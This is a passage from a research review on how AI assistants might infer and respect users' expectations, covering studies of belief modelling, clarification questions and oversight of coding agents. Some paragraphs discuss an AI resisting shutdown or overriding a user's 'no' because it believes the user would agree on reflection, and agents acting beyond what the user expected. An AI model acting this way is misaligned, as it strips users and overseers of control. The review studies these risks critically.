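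The program started with correct information about how the maze worked, what the user was trying to achieve and what form the forgetting took. It also assumed that the user acted almost optimally on whatever they remembered. The true decay rate was always one of the 11 it considered, which satisfied an assumption researchers call *realizability*, that the truth is among the possibilities the program can represent. The same model also generated the users, so the experiment couldn't show whether it fits real people. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic users.

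Both studies also concern the user's beliefs about their surroundings, such as the tilt of a spacecraft or the object in a room, whereas the expectation criterion depends on the user's beliefs about what the assistant will do.

Knowing what someone wants may not be enough to predict what they will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for AI agents that act on an internal model of the world. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments work in ordinary patients, and doctors want to know which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done. In one, the first treatment would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and the second in 80 per cent. In the other, the first would succeed in 80 per cent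 and the second in 40 per cent. Past behaviour therefore isn't enough to predict which treatment the AI would choose.

The mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being a machine, so it also applies to users. An assistant that has learned how its user reacts to file-cleaning may have no basis for predicting how they would react after an update lets it make payments. However, Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice without being able to predict the actual one. That would often be enough for an assistant, which only needs to know that an action is unacceptable.

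### Working back from known beliefs

People who rate an AI system's work during training rate what they think it did, which may differ from what it did. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to treat the rating as a judgement of the behaviour the person believed they saw.

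Earlier work by Lang and others represented such a belief as a function that takes what the person observed and returns a probability for every *trajectory*, meaning every complete sequence of states and actions that might have produced it. Lang and Forré think it unrealistic that people hold beliefs of this kind. They assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid, and that the belief function returns how strongly the person believes each feature to be present. The older version is a special case of theirs. The person's rating of an observation $o$ is then

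$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is the believed strength of feature $\omega$ and $R_\omega$ is how much the person values it. The true value of a trajectory uses the same $R_\omega$ with the features' actual strengths.

In one of their examples, a person rates blocks of code. The table gives the strengths that the person believes each feature to have.

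| Code block | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block 5 contains a security flaw that the person missed. If they rate only blocks 2 to 5, the ratings determine the value they place on the other three features but not on security flaws, because they never believed they were looking at one. A system that learned from these ratings could conclude that the person likes security flaws. Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* left by the ratings as the set of all changes to the true values of trajectories that would not change any of the person's ratings.

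Adding block 1 removes the ambiguity, because the rating of block 1 minus the rating of block 5 equals the value the person places on a flaw. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the person believed they saw in various observations. Lang and Forré call such a model *complete*. A model can also be complete because the developer already knows something about the person's values, for instance that anyone who likes one feature dislikes another to the same degree.

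All of this requires the developer to know what the person believed. If the person rates only blocks 2 to 5, and the developer wrongly thinks they noticed the flaw in block 5, the developer would calculate that the person is indifferent to security flaws.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, but show that a looser model can be enough. It must be complete and able to reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might already contain the features that people use, but they haven't tested this. Under this approach, the developer doesn't have to know the true model, but must make the weaker assumption that the large model's features include the person's.

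To infer a user's credences from behaviour, an assistant needs to know the user's values. Lang and Forré's method can find those values, but only if the user's beliefs are already known, so the assistant has to start with one or the other. The beliefs in Lang and Forré's model are also about what an AI system has done, so a developer would have to adapt the model to cover users' predictions.

### Predicting the user's answers

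Kosoy, who proposed the Hippocratic principle, considers an AI that learns about its user partly by asking questions. She identifies two difficulties. The user's beliefs may be too complex for the AI to model accurately, in which case realizability fails and any guarantee that assumes it no longer applies. Users may also change their minds in ways that follow neither Bayes' theorem nor any other rule the AI could learn. For example, a user might be happy for the assistant to move the photos on Monday but object on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between.

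For fickle users, she suggests treating the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with that moment's beliefs and preferences. The AI's conduct on Monday is then judged by the beliefs and preferences of Monday's user. That user may also have beliefs about how their views will change. If they expect to be better informed on Tuesday, the AI has a reason to wait before doing anything irreversible.

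To deal with failed realizability, Kosoy treats the user's beliefs as a list of answers to possible questions instead of searching for a true description of the user. The AI draws questions at random from a fixed distribution, predicts each answer and then asks. If its predictions keep succeeding, it has learned something about the user without assuming anything about how their beliefs work. It can then take only actions that this information shows to be safe. Kosoy hopes this will keep the AI's dangerousness low even when it can't model its user.

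Suppose the assistant asks 300 questions and predicts every answer correctly. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.01, so the assistant can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would get no more than about 1 per cent of such questions wrong. To lower this limit to 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 correct predictions in a row.

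The limit applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution. If one question in 1,000 concerns the project folders, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 will mention them. The assistant could be wrong about the folders every time and still have an error rate of only 0.1 per cent. The assistant also doesn't choose its actions at random. As with predicted approval, if it searches many strategies for the one that frees the most space, it may well pick one it has misjudged. A developer would do better to draw most of the questions from the strategies the assistant is inclined to use, and to test it separately on those that can't be undone.

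Asking would distinguish the two users who stopped the photo move. If they answered accurately, one would say they had thought the probability of the move was 0.5, and the other would say 0. But people may not act on the credences they report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this, developed for language models. If an agent acts on its stated belief, then once an observer knows that belief, the agent's actions should give no further information about the truth. Suppose the laptop user says every day that there is a 5 per cent chance the assistant will move the photos, but tends to copy them to a memory stick only on the days when it does. If the user's preferences are the same every day and the copying doesn't affect the assistant, the user can't be acting on the stated 5 per cent, whatever those preferences are. So behaviour can sometimes refute a stated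 credence even when it couldn't have revealed the real one.

Kosoy's argument also assumes that the answers change slowly, which she concedes is probably unrealistic. A user might answer the same ordinary questions differently if they were asked in a different order. She replies that where a user's beliefs are incoherent, several interpretations will be equally plausible and any of them should be good enough. This seems too permissive when the interpretations differ on something irreversible. If the user's answers about the project folders depend on the wording of the question, the assistant should follow the answer that protects the folders.

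Kosoy herself raises a more serious objection. Some researchers hope to help users judge difficult questions through *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of them. An AI can become confident about how the user will answer a question, but no finite number of tests can make it certain that no rebuttal would change the answer. The user might agree that the assistant can remove the duplicate music library, then change their mind on hearing that only that copy contains their playlists. The assistant could test some rebuttals, but the one that matters may not have occurred to anyone. She concludes that if an AI needs debate to learn what its user thinks, a limit on its dangerousness may be unachievable.

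The objection is less serious for the threshold rule, which depends on what the user expects when they give the instruction, before anyone has argued with them. It is much more serious for the view that an assistant should do nothing harmful according to the user's own beliefs, because those beliefs have to include what the user would conclude from evidence they haven't yet seen.

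## How well do current systems predict expectations?

An assistant may be able to guess a user's expectations well enough to be useful, even if it can't work them out exactly. Researchers have tested language models on several related tasks, such as guessing what a user wants from an answer or noticing that a request is based on a mistake. The threshold rule requires a slightly different task, estimating how likely the user thinks each strategy is.

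### Guessing what users want from an answer

The largest of these tests is ExpectBench, which Li, Wang and colleagues built from 4.8 million real conversations with ChatGPT (*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, 2026). They reasoned that people seldom state everything they want in their first message but often reveal the rest when they react to the reply.

They kept conversations of 3 to 15 turns and left out coding and mathematics, where an answer is usually either right or wrong. A language model then read each user's first request and follow-up messages and listed the expectations the follow-ups revealed. Its instructions were to ignore new requests, trivial edits and anything the user hadn't expressed. In one conversation, a user pasted in a CV and a job advertisement and asked for a cover letter. Over seven follow-ups, the user asked for three paragraphs,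 a less grandiose tone, a witty joke and a mention of their recent return to America from China. The model condensed these into five expectations, including that the letter should be engaging and have some subtle humour.

The benchmark has 12,000 conversations and 34,876 expectations, an average of 2.91 per conversation. To test a model, the researchers give it only the user's request. A judge then rates its reply against each expectation, from 1 (not satisfied at all) to 5 (fully satisfied).

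The judge is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Four people checked its scores by rating replies against 283 of the expectations, using the same instructions. GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with theirs, at 0.963. Cohen's kappa, which measures how often raters give the same score beyond what chance would produce, was 0.626, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o therefore seems to rank replies much as people do, though it doesn't always give the same score.

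Li and colleagues tested six models. GPT-4o did best, with an average of 2.72, and five small open models scored between 2.00 and 2.69. All six did better at organising their replies coherently than at giving practical advice or keeping to the user's constraints.

In a second test, the models had to predict from the user's request what the user would expect of the reply. Even with ten guesses, the best model predicted only about 40 per cent of the expectations.

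Li and colleagues then tried to improve the replies with a method called LENS. A small model reads the request and represents what the user probably wants as numbers instead of text. A second component, the only part that needs training, converts these numbers into a form that the main model can use when it writes its reply. LENS raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.17 to 2.37 and that of Mistral-7B from 2.39 to 2.50. The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the two models on replies that GPT-4o had written to satisfy the listed expectations, which raised their scores to 2.33 and 2.44.

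The scores are low partly because the benchmark tests what people ask for in follow-ups, and people use follow-ups to ask for what the first reply lacked. Suppose a user has ten wishes and the first reply meets seven. The follow-ups will mention only the other three, so the benchmark will test only those. A new model that met only the same seven wishes would get the lowest possible score. The benchmark also leaves out users who were happy with the first reply and had nothing to add. The average of 2.72 therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-4o satisfies users in general.

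Some of the expectations may not have existed when the user wrote the request. The person who wanted a cover letter complained that one draft was grandiose and the next too excited, and may have formed both opinions only after reading them. Nobody could have predicted all of the expectations from the first message, so even an excellent model would score below 100 per cent.

ExpectBench also measures what people want from a text, which differs from what they predict. The user wanted a joke in the cover letter, but may have thought it very unlikely that an AI system would include one without being asked. A model could do extremely well on this benchmark and still fail to predict that the laptop user sees only a 5% chance that the assistant will move their photos.

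### Noticing what the user has wrong

GPT-4o is several generations old, and the other five models were small. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark, released in February 2026 and revised that autumn, tests whether a model can tell that a request rests on a false belief, and whether it can still help.

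In one example, a program stops with an error because it can't find a software package. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment with its own set of packages, so reinstalling the package doesn't fix the error.

The users in the benchmark are simulated. Ruan and colleagues had a language model write 390 cases from existing test material on software, education, culture and personal preferences. Each case includes the actual situation, what the user has seen of it, what they wrongly believe, and the request they make as a result. The model also wrote a ten-turn history in which the user acts on the false belief. Another model scored the cases for realism and consistency, and the researchers discarded those that still scored badly after five rounds of revision.

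The model under test receives the request, what the user has seen, and sometimes part of the history. It has to infer the user's belief, describe the user's background and propose a solution. A judge, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, then marks each answer against a checklist of yes-or-no points written for that case. A score of 40 means the answers covered 40 per cent of the points on average, not that the model solved 40 per cent of the cases. On a sample of 300 answers, the judge's marks closely matched those of human experts.

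The table gives each model's average across the four subjects. For the first two columns of scores, the researchers asked the model for the user's belief and the solution separately. For the last two, they told the model to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution.

| Model | Belief | Solution | Solution using the inferred belief | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
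| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 | 20 | 31 | 62 |

Telling the models to think about the user's belief improved their solutions, by 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the same model to reason step by step gave a score of only 26, so the improvement didn't come just from thinking for longer. Ruan and colleagues also found that giving models the user's actual belief and background generally improved the solutions, while giving them those of a user from another case made the solutions worse on average. The models apparently have some ability to infer what a user believes but don't reliably use it unless told to.

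Part of the gain may come from how the answers were graded. The instructions for writing the checklists required an answer to refute the user's misconception explicitly, so a prompt that tells a model to consider the user's belief also hints at what the judge checks for.

The history improved the solutions more than anything else. But ten turns of a user trying to fix something also reveal a lot about the fault, so a model could use them to diagnose the problem without understanding the user any better. Scores for identifying the user's belief rose less, from 55 to 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

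Training can also help. Ruan and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for identifying the user's belief and background and for solving the problem. With ten turns of history, this training raised the model's average solution score from 32 to 41.

These scores don't measure how often an agent responds correctly to a real user's mistake. To study this, the researchers asked people with software expertise to read 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 47 of them, the programmer's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The readers attributed 42 of these flawed instructions to something the programmer had missed or assumed.

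| What the agent did | Sessions (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Followed the flawed instruction literally | 22 |
| Asked for clarification but missed the underlying mistake | 16 |
| Recognised the mistake and acted on it | 9 |

The agents were right in about 19 per cent of these sessions. The researchers picked only sessions with more than eight turns, which may include an unusual number of difficult tasks.

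Mistakes like these affect what users expect. Someone who thinks a package is missing expects the assistant to install it, and an assistant that doesn't notice this belief will probably misjudge the expectation. But solving the user's real problem can conflict with avoiding surprise. An agent that silently switches the program to the right environment fixes the error in a way the user didn't expect. Under the threshold rule, it would have to explain the user's mistake and check in before switching.

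### Simulating a particular person's beliefs

An assistant with no record of its user might guess their beliefs from their age, occupation and personality. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this kind of guess on 391 people in the UK. The participants gave their views on three topics before and after reading comments from Reddit. Six language models received a description of each participant, based on demographic and personality data, and tried to reproduce that person's answers.

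All six models failed to reproduce the participants' initial views. The models also failed to reproduce how people changed their minds when they started from their own predictions of those views. Personal details about the participants made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic initial views. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking a new user one question about what they expect than by collecting personal details.

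Models also have trouble predicting the beliefs of groups. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compares the spread of beliefs that models produced with the spread among real people, and reports significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons. An assistant's starting assumptions about what a typical user expects would be better based on surveys of users than on a model's guesses.

In another experiment, the models had much more information. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had people play a six-round game with each of five AI agents that had different personalities. In every round, the person could talk to the agent before deciding whether to cooperate. People cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one, but language models given the conversations and earlier decisions predicted nearly the same level of cooperation with both. The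 models' predictions did follow what people said they would do.

These predictions were about behaviour rather than expectations, but the same weakness would matter for an assistant. How likely a user thinks an assistant is to delete their project folders should depend heavily on which assistant it is. A model that responds to what the user says but not to the user's experience with that assistant would miss much of this.

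### What users predict that AI will do

Other research studies people's predictions about AI systems. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is an early large study of how people generalise from seeing a model succeed or fail. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

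For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change anyone's mind about how it would do on the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, tells people little about whether it can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

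They then tested how well various programs could predict whether an answer would change people's estimates. Each program's score was the probability that it would rank a pair that changed people's minds above a pair that didn't, so guessing would score 0.50. A simple rule based only on whether the model had answered correctly scored 0.60. BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, scored 0.81, while the much larger GPT-4 scored 0.64. The comparison favours BERT, which was trained on more than 18,000 of the examples, whereas GPT-4 was given only ten in its prompt. Still, the result is encouraging for predicting users' expectations, because it shows that people revise their beliefs about AI in regular ways that a program can learn from enough data.

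People's generalisations were often wrong. Those who saw Llama-2, an open model, work out the players' positions in a story about a football match became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question, which it got wrong. Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs to estimate what would happen if people used a model only for questions they were confident it could answer. When people needed to be just over 50 per cent confident, GPT-4 did best of the eight models. When they needed to be 99 per cent confident, it did worst because a few good answers made people overconfident, though the differences between models were small.

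An assistant could cause the same kind of overconfidence. A user who watches it correctly identify a duplicate music library may conclude that it can also tell which project folders are still in use. But Vafa and colleagues asked only whether a model would be right, and an assistant can perfectly carry out a strategy that its user never expected.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) came closer to this by asking people to predict what an AI system would choose on someone's behalf. The 300 American participants first made nine decisions about money themselves. In one, they chose how many of 100 tokens to risk on a bet with a 35 per cent chance of paying back three times the stake. In others, they decided how much to give to a stranger or whether to cooperate with one. They then predicted the average choice GPT-4o would make for a busy user facing the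 same problems, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the right answer.

On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Participants also tended to expect the AI system to choose as they did, so someone who liked to gamble expected it to gamble too. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. He and colleagues later asked another 300 people to predict what other people would choose. This group assumed that others were like themselves to about the same degree, but their predictions were considerably more accurate.

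He and colleagues describe the two errors with a formula. A user expects the AI system to choose

$$\rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,\bar a + r\,b$$

where $a$ is what the user would choose, $\bar a$ is what people would choose on average, and $b$ is the difference between the AI system's choice and that average. The weight $\rho$ is the extent to which users assume that the system is like them, and $r$ is how much of the true difference they foresee. A user with accurate expectations would have $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$.

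Suppose a user would risk 80 tokens, the average person would risk 50, and the AI system risks 30, so $b$ is −20. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $r = 0.3$, the user expects the system to risk 32 + 30 − 6 = 56 tokens, nearly twice what it actually risks.

This kind of error can make users worse off when an AI system improves. Suppose the harm from a decision is the square of its distance from the ideal one, and a user who decides without studying the problem does 1 unit of harm on average. The AI system is always off by 2.1, which does 4.41 units of harm, but the user foresees only half of this bias and expects about 1.10, so they sensibly keep the decision. An update then reduces the bias to 1.9. The user now expects about 0.90 units of harm and lets the system decide, but the actual harm is 3.61. If studying the problem would have taken more than 1 unit of effort, the user would have decided without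 studying it, so the update raises their average loss from 1 unit to 3.61.

This experiment also used GPT-4o, and He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people predict. But they expect that users' tendency to assume an AI system is like them will last longer, because people with different preferences can't all be right about a system that makes the same choice for everyone.

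Their finding suggests that if people expect an AI system to do roughly what they would do, a model of the user's behaviour, like the one a quantilizer needs, could also provide a first guess at the user's expectations. It would be only a first guess, because the participants predicted a single number for each problem, which doesn't show how confident they were. A person who predicts 56 may be almost certain of it or have very little idea.

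Other studies record whether an agent departed from what users expected, but not how likely users thought a departure was. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people using AI agents, has a category for cases in which the agent followed a different process from the one the user expected. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), participants rated an agent's proposed actions, including how likely they would have been to think of each action themselves. This resembles Schiller and colleagues' proposed test that users should recognise an assistant's actions as something they could have done. But participants gave their ratings after seeing the action, when it may have seemed more obvious than it would have beforehand.

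### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked users how likely they think an agent is to use different strategies and then scored a model's estimates of their answers. A researcher could do this by combining existing methods.

Participants would give a real agent a task, such as freeing up disk space, and write down what they thought it might do before they let it start. They would then see a list of strategies, including "something else", and divide 100 points among them by how likely each seemed. The researcher could pay them using a scoring rule under which honest answers earn the most on average. The agent should work on a copy of the participant's disk so that the risk of losing folders doesn't distort the answers, as it can with bets.

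Someone who had never thought of duplicate music files may give that strategy 10 points because it is on the list. A second group could therefore assign points without a list, using only the strategies they think of themselves, to show how much the list changes people's answers. Participants should also say which strategies they regard as essentially the same, so that the researcher can group them as users would.

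A language model would receive the same instruction, along with a record of what the participant had previously asked the agent to do and seen it do. It would then estimate how the participant had divided the points. The researcher could measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, using the formula for Bayesian surprise but replacing the new beliefs with the participant's credences and the old beliefs with the model's estimates.

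This measure is zero for a perfect estimate, but it isn't enough for an assistant that uses a threshold. Suppose two models estimate the laptop user's credences.

| Strategy | User's credence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear caches and trash | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| List large files for review | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Move old photos to cloud storage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Delete old project folders | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

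Model A has the lower overall error, at 0.12 bits compared with 0.19 for model B. But at a threshold of 0.10, an assistant that relied on model A would delete the project folders without asking, while one that relied on model B would make the right decision about all four strategies. The researcher should also count how often each model would let an assistant use a strategy that the user thought unlikely, and report irreversible strategies separately.

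The scores would be hard to interpret without a comparison. One comparison is the average of the other participants' answers, which a developer could obtain from a survey and use for everyone. Another is what the participant would have done alone, since people seem to expect AI systems to resemble them. Participants could also answer the same questions again a few days later, before seeing the agent do anything. If their two answers differed by 0.10 bits on average, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to do much better.

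The experiment should run over several sessions, because expectations change as people watch an agent work. Following Vafa and colleagues, the researcher could show some participants a success and others a mistake, then test whether the model predicts how each group revises its credences. An update that lets the agent make payments would be a harder test.

If a model estimated each person's credences clearly better than the average of other participants' credences did, an assistant could reasonably use the model to apply the threshold rule to each user. If the model did no better, the developer could use the survey average for everyone instead of modelling each user, but this would surprise people with unusual expectations more often.

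## Does checking in first solve the problem?

An assistant would have less need to predict its user's expectations if it could ask about them. Asking also answers an objection to any limit based on what users foresee. The best strategy is often one the user would never have thought of, so without check-ins, such a limit would make the assistant about as inventive as its user.

### Strategies the user wouldn't have thought of

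Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, put a version of this objection to Christiano. He argued that people make many mistakes in pursuing their own goals, such as failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy. An AI system that defers to its user about what to do will go along with those mistakes, so it will do much worse than a system that correctly understands the user's goals and plans for them as well as it can. Dai thinks this matters most when other AI systems can take advantage of the mistakes.

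Checking in first solves part of the problem. The laptop user never thought of looking for a duplicate music library, but can decide in seconds whether to remove one, so they can still free up the disk space by answering one question. This works only for strategies the user can judge. If the assistant suggests converting the disk to a format that compresses files automatically, a user who doesn't know what that involves may well refuse and miss out on the benefit.

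Christiano replied that the wishes he had in mind could be quite broad. A user might want an AI system to make money and leave them in control of it, without having a view on which business to start. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to treat these wishes as narrow when arguing that his approach was safe and as broad when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano explained that he meant what people would prefer on reflection. Dai asked whether such a system would resist its user's attempt to shut it down if it believed that the user, on reflection, would want it to keep running.

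Check-ins have the same problem. An assistant that goes by what its user would want on reflection could treat an actual "no" as one more mistake by the user. If it always accepts a "no" instead, it will sometimes have to give up a good strategy. The loss is small when the task is tidying a disk, but it could be much larger for a company whose competitors accept no such limit.

### When a question is worth asking

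Questions take up the user's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. Let $p$ be the probability that the user would object to an action, $L$ the loss if the assistant goes ahead and the user does object, and $c$ the cost of interrupting. A simple rule is

$$\text{ask if } p \times L > c, \text{ and otherwise act.}$$

Suppose an unwanted action would waste 60 minutes of the user's time and a question would take 1 minute. If there is a 5% chance that the user would object, acting without asking has an expected loss of 3 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, so it should act. The two options are equally good when the chance is 1 in 60.

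Unlike a threshold on the user's credence, this rule takes account of what is at stake. It also shows when surprise is a good reason to ask. In the invented example of 1,000 actions, the user objected to 40 of the 100 that surprised them (a rate of 0.4) and 10 of the 900 that didn't (about 0.011). If an unwanted action wastes 60 minutes, the assistant should ask about the surprising actions and carry out the others without asking. If it wastes 2 minutes, the assistant shouldn't ask about any of them, and if it wastes 2 hours, it should ask about them all. For this user, asking only about surprising actions is the best policy when an unwanted action wastes between 2.5 and 90 minutes.

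The assistant can also drop a strategy. The user would almost certainly refuse to let it delete the old project folders, so it would do better to clear the caches without asking about the folders. Microsoft similarly advises designers that a system uncertain about a user's goals should either find out which goal they mean or scale back what it does.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model work out whether a question is worth asking. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each possible question, it predicts the likely answers, revises its probabilities after each one, and calculates how much better its best action would then turn out on average. It subtracts a penalty for asking from that gain and asks the question with the largest remainder. If no question's gain exceeds its penalty, the model acts without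 asking.

They tried this with two models on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. One alternative was for the model to keep asking questions until it was confident enough, but a fixed level of confidence doesn't account for the stakes. A model that is 90 per cent sure can reasonably guess which animal someone is thinking of, but should perhaps ask another question before it names a disease.

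Sometimes acting and letting the user correct the result takes less effort than asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by having the model also simulate how the user would respond to a finished action. When users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, the method often calculated that asking first had no advantage. On a household planning task without such corrections, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the users in these tests. A real user may not notice that anything needs correcting, as when the assistant moves the photos on the night before a flight.

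All of these methods need an estimate of how the user will react, although asking was meant to replace such estimates. Dong and colleagues' model has to predict the answers to a question before it can decide whether to ask. An assistant that puts the chance of an objection at 0.01 when it is really 0.05 will go ahead without asking, and so miss the answer that would have shown its mistake. Experience corrects such errors slowly. With a loss of 60 minutes, the assistant would need about 180 approvals in a row for similar actions to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below 1 in 60.

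The assistant's estimate of the chance that the user would object can be rough when the loss is very large or very small. If an unwanted action would destroy 100 hours of work, the assistant should ask unless that chance is below 1 in 6,000, which it could rarely establish. If the user can undo the action in a minute and a half, the assistant should ask only when the chance is above two in three. It needs a good model of its user mainly for the cases in between.

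### Do agents ask when they should?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether programming agents notice that an instruction is incomplete. They took 500 real bug reports and had GPT-4o rewrite each one without most of its detail. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user. It answered questions using only the full report, and replied that it didn't have the information if the report lacked it.

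The agents almost never asked anything without encouragement. When the researchers made them ask, the agents solved up to 74 per cent more of the incomplete tasks than without asking. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of them, reached 89 per cent of its success rate on the full reports.

In another test, each agent received either a full or an incomplete report and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers told some agents only that they could ask if anything was unclear. They told others that asking was critical to success. The table gives the percentage of incomplete reports on which the agent failed to ask and the percentage of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

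| Agent's model | Failed to ask, mild prompt | Asked needlessly, mild prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not the report was complete. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but capability alone doesn't seem enough. Qwen 3 Coder was about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4 but never asked a question. In more recent experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when set to reason for longer.

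What an assistant asks also matters. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per task, while Qwen averaged six when forced to ask and learned only slightly more. Some of Deepseek's questions were so technical that the person who reported the fault probably couldn't have answered them.

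Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to ask better questions. They first found that removing information from reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. They then rewarded the model for asking about the kinds of information most closely linked to success, and for asking things a user could plausibly answer, such as what an error message contained. An agent using the model's questions solved 36.8 per cent of tasks, the same share as one using GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because the extra answers filled the agent's instructions with irrelevant material.

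In all of these programming experiments, agents asked questions to get missing information. But an agent can have all the information it needs and still be about to complete the task in a way the user would hate. The experiments measured whether the agent's code worked, so an agent that fixed the fault but also deleted a project folder could still have scored full marks.

Counting questions also leaves out how much attention each one takes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets a maximum number of questions per task and adds a penalty for those that aren't very useful. A question that a judge scores at 8 out of 10 for expected usefulness adds 0.2 to the penalty, and a useless one adds 1. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects the results of a task, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. The 1 minute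 in the example could therefore be 10 for a user in the middle of writing something difficult.

### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in more than 40 per cent.

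Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

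Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for half a million stops. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches, while only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Users interrupted to supply technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent.

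These figures show that agents do ask, but not that they ask at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should. The data also come almost entirely from programming, where people can test the result and usually restore an earlier version. Letting an agent act and then correcting it is a good policy under those conditions, but it is much worse when the agent sends emails.

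### Approval without attention

A check-in protects the user only if they consider the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they see.

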